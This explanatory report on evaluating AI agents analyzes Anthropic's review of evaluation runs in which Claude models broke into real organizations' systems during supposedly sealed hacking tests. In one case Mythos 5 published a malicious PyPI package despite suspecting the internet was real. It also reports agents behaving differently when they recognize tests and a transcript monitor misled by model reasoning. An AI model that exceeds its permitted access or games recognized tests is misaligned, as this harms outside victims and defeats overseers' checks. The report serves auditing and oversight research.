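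An evaluator can exclude the runs in which the agent mentions a test, but this works only if the agent never recognizes a test without mentioning it and the remaining runs resemble ordinary use. Excluding runs also raises the upper bound on the violation rate. If 1,000 runs contain no violation and the agent mentions a test in half of them, 500 remain, and the bound given by the rule of three rises from 0.3 to 0.6 percent.

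More realistic tests are a better remedy. To check its simulation, OpenAI gave a model pairs of real and simulated runs and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean it couldn't tell them apart. A company that already uses an agent can go further and review transcripts from ordinary work. The migration company could check a random sample of last month's migrations for restore tests, with no artificial setup for the agent to notice. This option isn't available before an agent's first release, or for situations too dangerous to wait for.

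### How much weight a process finding deserves

These failures weaken the evidence from a clean transcript more than the evidence from an observed violation. Suppose a careful agent always checks what uses a storage volume before deleting it, a careless one skips this check in 30 percent of test runs, and a reviewer considers the agent equally likely to be either. A single unchecked deletion shows that the agent is careless. If the agent behaves normally in tests, ten clean runs lower the probability that it is careless from 50 percent to 2.7 percent, because a careless agent would produce them only 2.8 percent of the time.

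Now suppose there is an even chance that a careless agent recognizes every test and checks carefully throughout. The probability of ten clean runs from a careless agent is then

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7^10 = 0.514

and the probability that the agent is careless falls only to 34 percent. However many clean test runs follow, it can't fall below 33 percent, because an agent that always recognizes tests would pass all of them. More transcripts are equally unhelpful if the agent's reasoning consistently leaves out the real reason, or if training has taught it to imitate the step that reviewers look for. The reviewer needs a different kind of evidence, such as transcripts from real use or a direct check of the backups.

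An observed violation is usually strong evidence because the log of tool calls records what the agent did, regardless of the reasoning it wrote. The evidence is especially strong if the agent skipped a step that training rewarded. Reasoning that openly states a bad motive also deserves more weight than reasoning that states a good one, since an agent under pressure to look good has little to gain from inventing a bad motive.

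Breaking a rule is weak evidence of a bad decision if nobody has shown that the rule prevents harm. An example is the agent that broke a rule against writing to customers in the same message as a tool call. A violation in an artificial test is also weaker evidence of how an agent would behave in real use if the agent had good reason to believe that nothing real was at stake. A mistaken belief doesn't excuse the violation, because an agent that takes a real system for a simulation can do real damage.

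## A worked case of unnoticed harm: Anthropic's review of 141,006 evaluation runs

In 2026, several Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations during tests that their developer, Anthropic, had intended as sealed simulations. Anthropic found out only months after the first intrusion. It published its original account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on July 30 and has since corrected it in important respects.

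The tests were capture-the-flag challenges, a standard exercise in computer security. The model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". Anthropic told the models that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but not which systems they could attack. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environment, the models did have internet access. As is usual in such tests, they also ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released products.

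Three models entered real systems:

- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its fictional target, then came across a real company with almost the same name. In four separate runs it broke into that company's systems, and it gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database.
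- An internal research model lost contact with its target, searched the internet for it, and broke into an unrelated company's application.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic began searching its transcripts two days later and had identified all three incidents by July 24. They involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed.

In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and a seventh run. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organization's systems in January.

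### Why nobody noticed

A grader that checked only whether the models had found the flag would presumably have recorded two ordinary failures, because Mythos 5 ran out of time while preparing another package and the research model gave up its attack.

The victims didn't report anything either. By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Elsewhere in the same post, Anthropic says more broadly that the affected organizations had not detected the activity. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, reports this of all three, while Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reports it only of the two Anthropic had reached.

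One of the attacks did leave a visible trace when PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package within an hour, but Anthropic learned of the attack only from its own transcripts. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done.

### What a random audit would have found

Six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. Suppose Anthropic had audited a random sample of these runs instead of searching for internet access. If the auditors read *n* of the *N* transcripts and recognize every intrusion they see, the chance that they find at least one is approximately

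1 − (1 − n/N)^6

Auditors reading 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4 percent chance of finding at least one case. For a 95 percent chance, they would have had to read about 55,000, or 39 percent of the total. The rule of three gives a higher figure, about 70,000, because it assumes an unlimited supply of runs and doesn't account for how large a share of them the auditors would have read.

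Even an audit of 55,000 runs would have had only about a 13 percent chance of finding all three incidents. Four of the six runs involved the same company, but Mythos 5's attack occurred in a single run, which the audit would have had a 39 percent chance of including.

No random sample of the 141,006 runs could have revealed the January incident. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the transcripts in which a model might have had internet access, and the agent had missed a set of them that included the January run.

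The figure of 1 in 23,500 is also a poor estimate of how likely a model is to attack a real system. BTW Media warns against using the 141,006 runs to calculate a failure rate, since they differ in model, task and configuration. Other ways of counting give very different results:

| Runs or transcripts counted | Cases found | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in Anthropic's wider search in September | 7 of about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
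| Runs in Anthropic's July review | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Tests of Mythos 5 by the UK's AI Security Institute | 9 of 43 | About 1 in 5 |

The last row comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and counted runs in which the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations. This category may be broader than the break-ins counted in the other rows, but that can hardly explain the whole difference.

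An intrusion requires an opportunity and a model that takes it. Many of the 481 million transcripts come from tasks that had nothing to do with hacking, so the intrusion rate across all of them mostly reflects how rare the opportunity was. A company that wants to know what the model would do with an open connection should give much more weight to the 43 tests, despite their small number.

### Months without a report

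The consequences came quickly. Other systems installed Mythos 5's package within an hour, but Anthropic didn't learn of the attack until July. The earliest of the three original incidents happened in April, about three months before the review, and the fourth incident remained unknown from January until August.

These delays are harder to correct for than ordinary reporting delays. An insurer can use past claims to estimate how many lawsuits are still to come. Anthropic had no such record, and it might have started searching much later without OpenAI's disclosure.

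In the meantime, Anthropic had to make decisions about its models. It runs these tests before releasing a model, and in June it published the system card for Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had no warning of misbehavior this severe from its pre-release checks.

The delay was much shorter when the victim noticed the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained and the FBI had been alerted.

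Another OpenAI case took longer to become known. On June 18, an agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it on September 10, twelve weeks after the event.

### What the transcripts revealed

The evidence of the intrusions had been in Anthropic's transcripts since the day of each run. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they happened but generally relied on automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards.

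The July search succeeded because Anthropic looked specifically for internet access in environments that should have been sealed, rather than for harm in general. Any such access violated a clear constraint, regardless of the model's understanding of its actions. But Anthropic chose this target only after reading about OpenAI's incident.

After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs such as public internet addresses and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2 percent, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

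Finding all four known incidents is limited evidence that the search works. A search that detects only 47 percent of incidents would have a 5 percent chance of finding all four. The known incidents may also have been easier to detect than any that remain, since Anthropic already knew what they looked like. Anthropic could estimate the miss rate better by planting transcripts altered to include other kinds of intrusion.

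Anthropic also tested whether the monitor it uses for internal agents, a language model that reads transcripts afterwards, would have caught the original three incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the messages and tool use, it flagged about 50 percent.

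Removing the reasoning isn't always better, however. The monitor caught the research model only because it wrote about the harm it had caused. The monitor didn't flag the tool calls or their results from the same run. A reviewer could judge each transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and investigate if either reading suggests a problem.

### Three responses to a real target

None of the models could have known about the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, so an information review shouldn't fault them for it. Their instructions said they were in a simulation, and such simulations often contain realistic details, so it was understandable that they treated the first real system they reached as part of the exercise. It is harder to judge how they responded as evidence accumulated that the system was real.

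In July, Anthropic based its answer mainly on what the models had written. For its September assessment, it also restarted the models from various points in the transcripts, sometimes after changing the evidence they saw, and observed what they did next.

| Model | How it interpreted the evidence | What it did | What the replays showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Recognized a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise | Continued the attack | It usually held back when told that access was forbidden |
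| Mythos 5 | Suspected it was on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation | Published the package | Stronger evidence changed what it said more than what it did |
| Research model | Decided the internet was a replica, then recognized a real company | Stopped | It rarely stopped when restarted from the same point |

*Opus 4.7* eventually recognized in all four runs that its target was real, and it never stopped for that reason. When Anthropic interrupted copies of one run to ask what the system was, the model put the chance that it belonged to an unrelated company at 25 percent on average. Let H be the harm from attacking an unrelated company and V the value of finding the flag on a legitimate target. Even by the model's own estimate, attacking was better than stopping only if

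0.75 × V > 0.25 × H

The flag would have to be worth more than a third of the harm. A better test score is worth far less than that, so this was a bad decision even if the model's beliefs were reasonable.

The model also rarely questioned whether it had permission, doing so in only 1.5 percent of replays. But it was less likely to continue when told that access was forbidden. It kept engaging with the company's site in about 69 percent of unmodified replays, in 23 percent when the site displayed a notice forbidding access, and in none when the notice came from the operator of the test. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented these four intrusions.

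Early in the run, before it acted, Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognize the authorities that had issued the security certificates, and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The certificates were genuine and the year was correct.

What the model had seen did not support this belief well. Anthropic showed each tool result separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 percent of the results to be from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly recognized such evidence only three times, or in about 1 percent of its actions. It never systematically tested whether the internet was real, although the stakes made testing worthwhile.

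The replays also cast doubt on whether the belief was the reason for the attack. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, stronger evidence of a real system raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45 percent. Only an unambiguous statement that the server was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

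The harm could have been much worse. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. Mythos 5 had no control over who installed its package, so the limited harm was luck and doesn't make its decision any better.

The research model spent about 50,000 tokens on reasoning and tests to establish whether the internet was real, but reached the wrong conclusion. Fresh copies of the model judged that 66 percent of the evidence from this period pointed to the real internet, whereas the model in the original run had judged that only 31 percent did. The model later recognized a real company's name, declared the company off limits and stopped attacking it.

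Stopping was a good decision, and in July it looked like the behavior Anthropic wanted, but a single run is weak evidence of how the model usually decides. When Anthropic restarted the model from that point and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5 percent of replays. It might have stopped later in the others. If it had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43 percent of the time. But Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and a model that has decided to continue may keep going.

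The design of the test also limited the models' options. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let the research model end an impossible task without penalty, the model did so in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to end its task after making its own target unreachable, but the command didn't work, and the model tried seven more times. It still shouldn't have attacked anyone else, but a reviewer should give it credit for trying to stop.

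Anthropic considered Opus 4.7's intrusion the most serious in its effects, but Mythos 5 probably made the worse decision. It published the package despite recognizing what that would mean on the real internet and having ample evidence that it was there. This put anyone who might install the package at risk. Opus 4.7 recklessly assumed it had permission, but it usually held back when told it did not. The research model made the best final decision, but only after it had broken into a real system.

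Anthropic cautioned in July that the incidents weren't a controlled comparison, because the models had different tasks and encountered different evidence. It later tested its models in the same simulated scenario, in which finding the flag required going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 22 percent for Opus 4.7 and about a third for the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This supports the harsher judgment of Mythos 5, but the rates don't show how often the models would act this way in real use. The automated tester tried to provoke misbehavior, and models that concluded the environment was simulated were right.

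### Criticism and independent review

Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, welcomed the disclosure but told Nolan that the apparent lack of real-time monitoring was concerning. Anthropic accepts much of this criticism. It has since introduced monitors that alert a person and block attempts to leave a test environment. It also now asks outside testers to state which systems are off limits and to confirm that each challenge can be solved.

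A more basic objection is that Anthropic investigated itself. It chose which transcripts to search, used its own model to read many of them, and decided how to describe the results. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew this reasoning, saying it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude said. It now attributes the incidents to the models' biased reasoning and recklessness as well as to the misconfiguration.

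The first interpretation was convenient for the company, which is a reason to want outside reviewers. But Anthropic itself published the correction, along with the Mythos 5 transcript and the finding that the research model had probably been lucky to stop. It also concluded that leaving certain alignment exercises out of Mythos 5's training had been a mistake. A developer concerned only with its reputation would have had little reason to publish these findings.

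Other developers may have less reason to search their transcripts for incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that a company is legally required to report an incident only once it knows about it, and that finding out can be very expensive. A company that never searches may therefore never have to report one.

Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to independently investigate all four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks and can be extended. For comparison, two METR employees and a contractor spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026),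 which reproduces METR's account.

METR had apparently not published its findings on Anthropic's incidents by early November, though it had published two other reviews of the company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions. The other review, on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research, is also separate from the investigation of the incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

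Collecting material for METR's outside investigation has already led Anthropic to discover the overlooked transcripts and, with them, the January incident.
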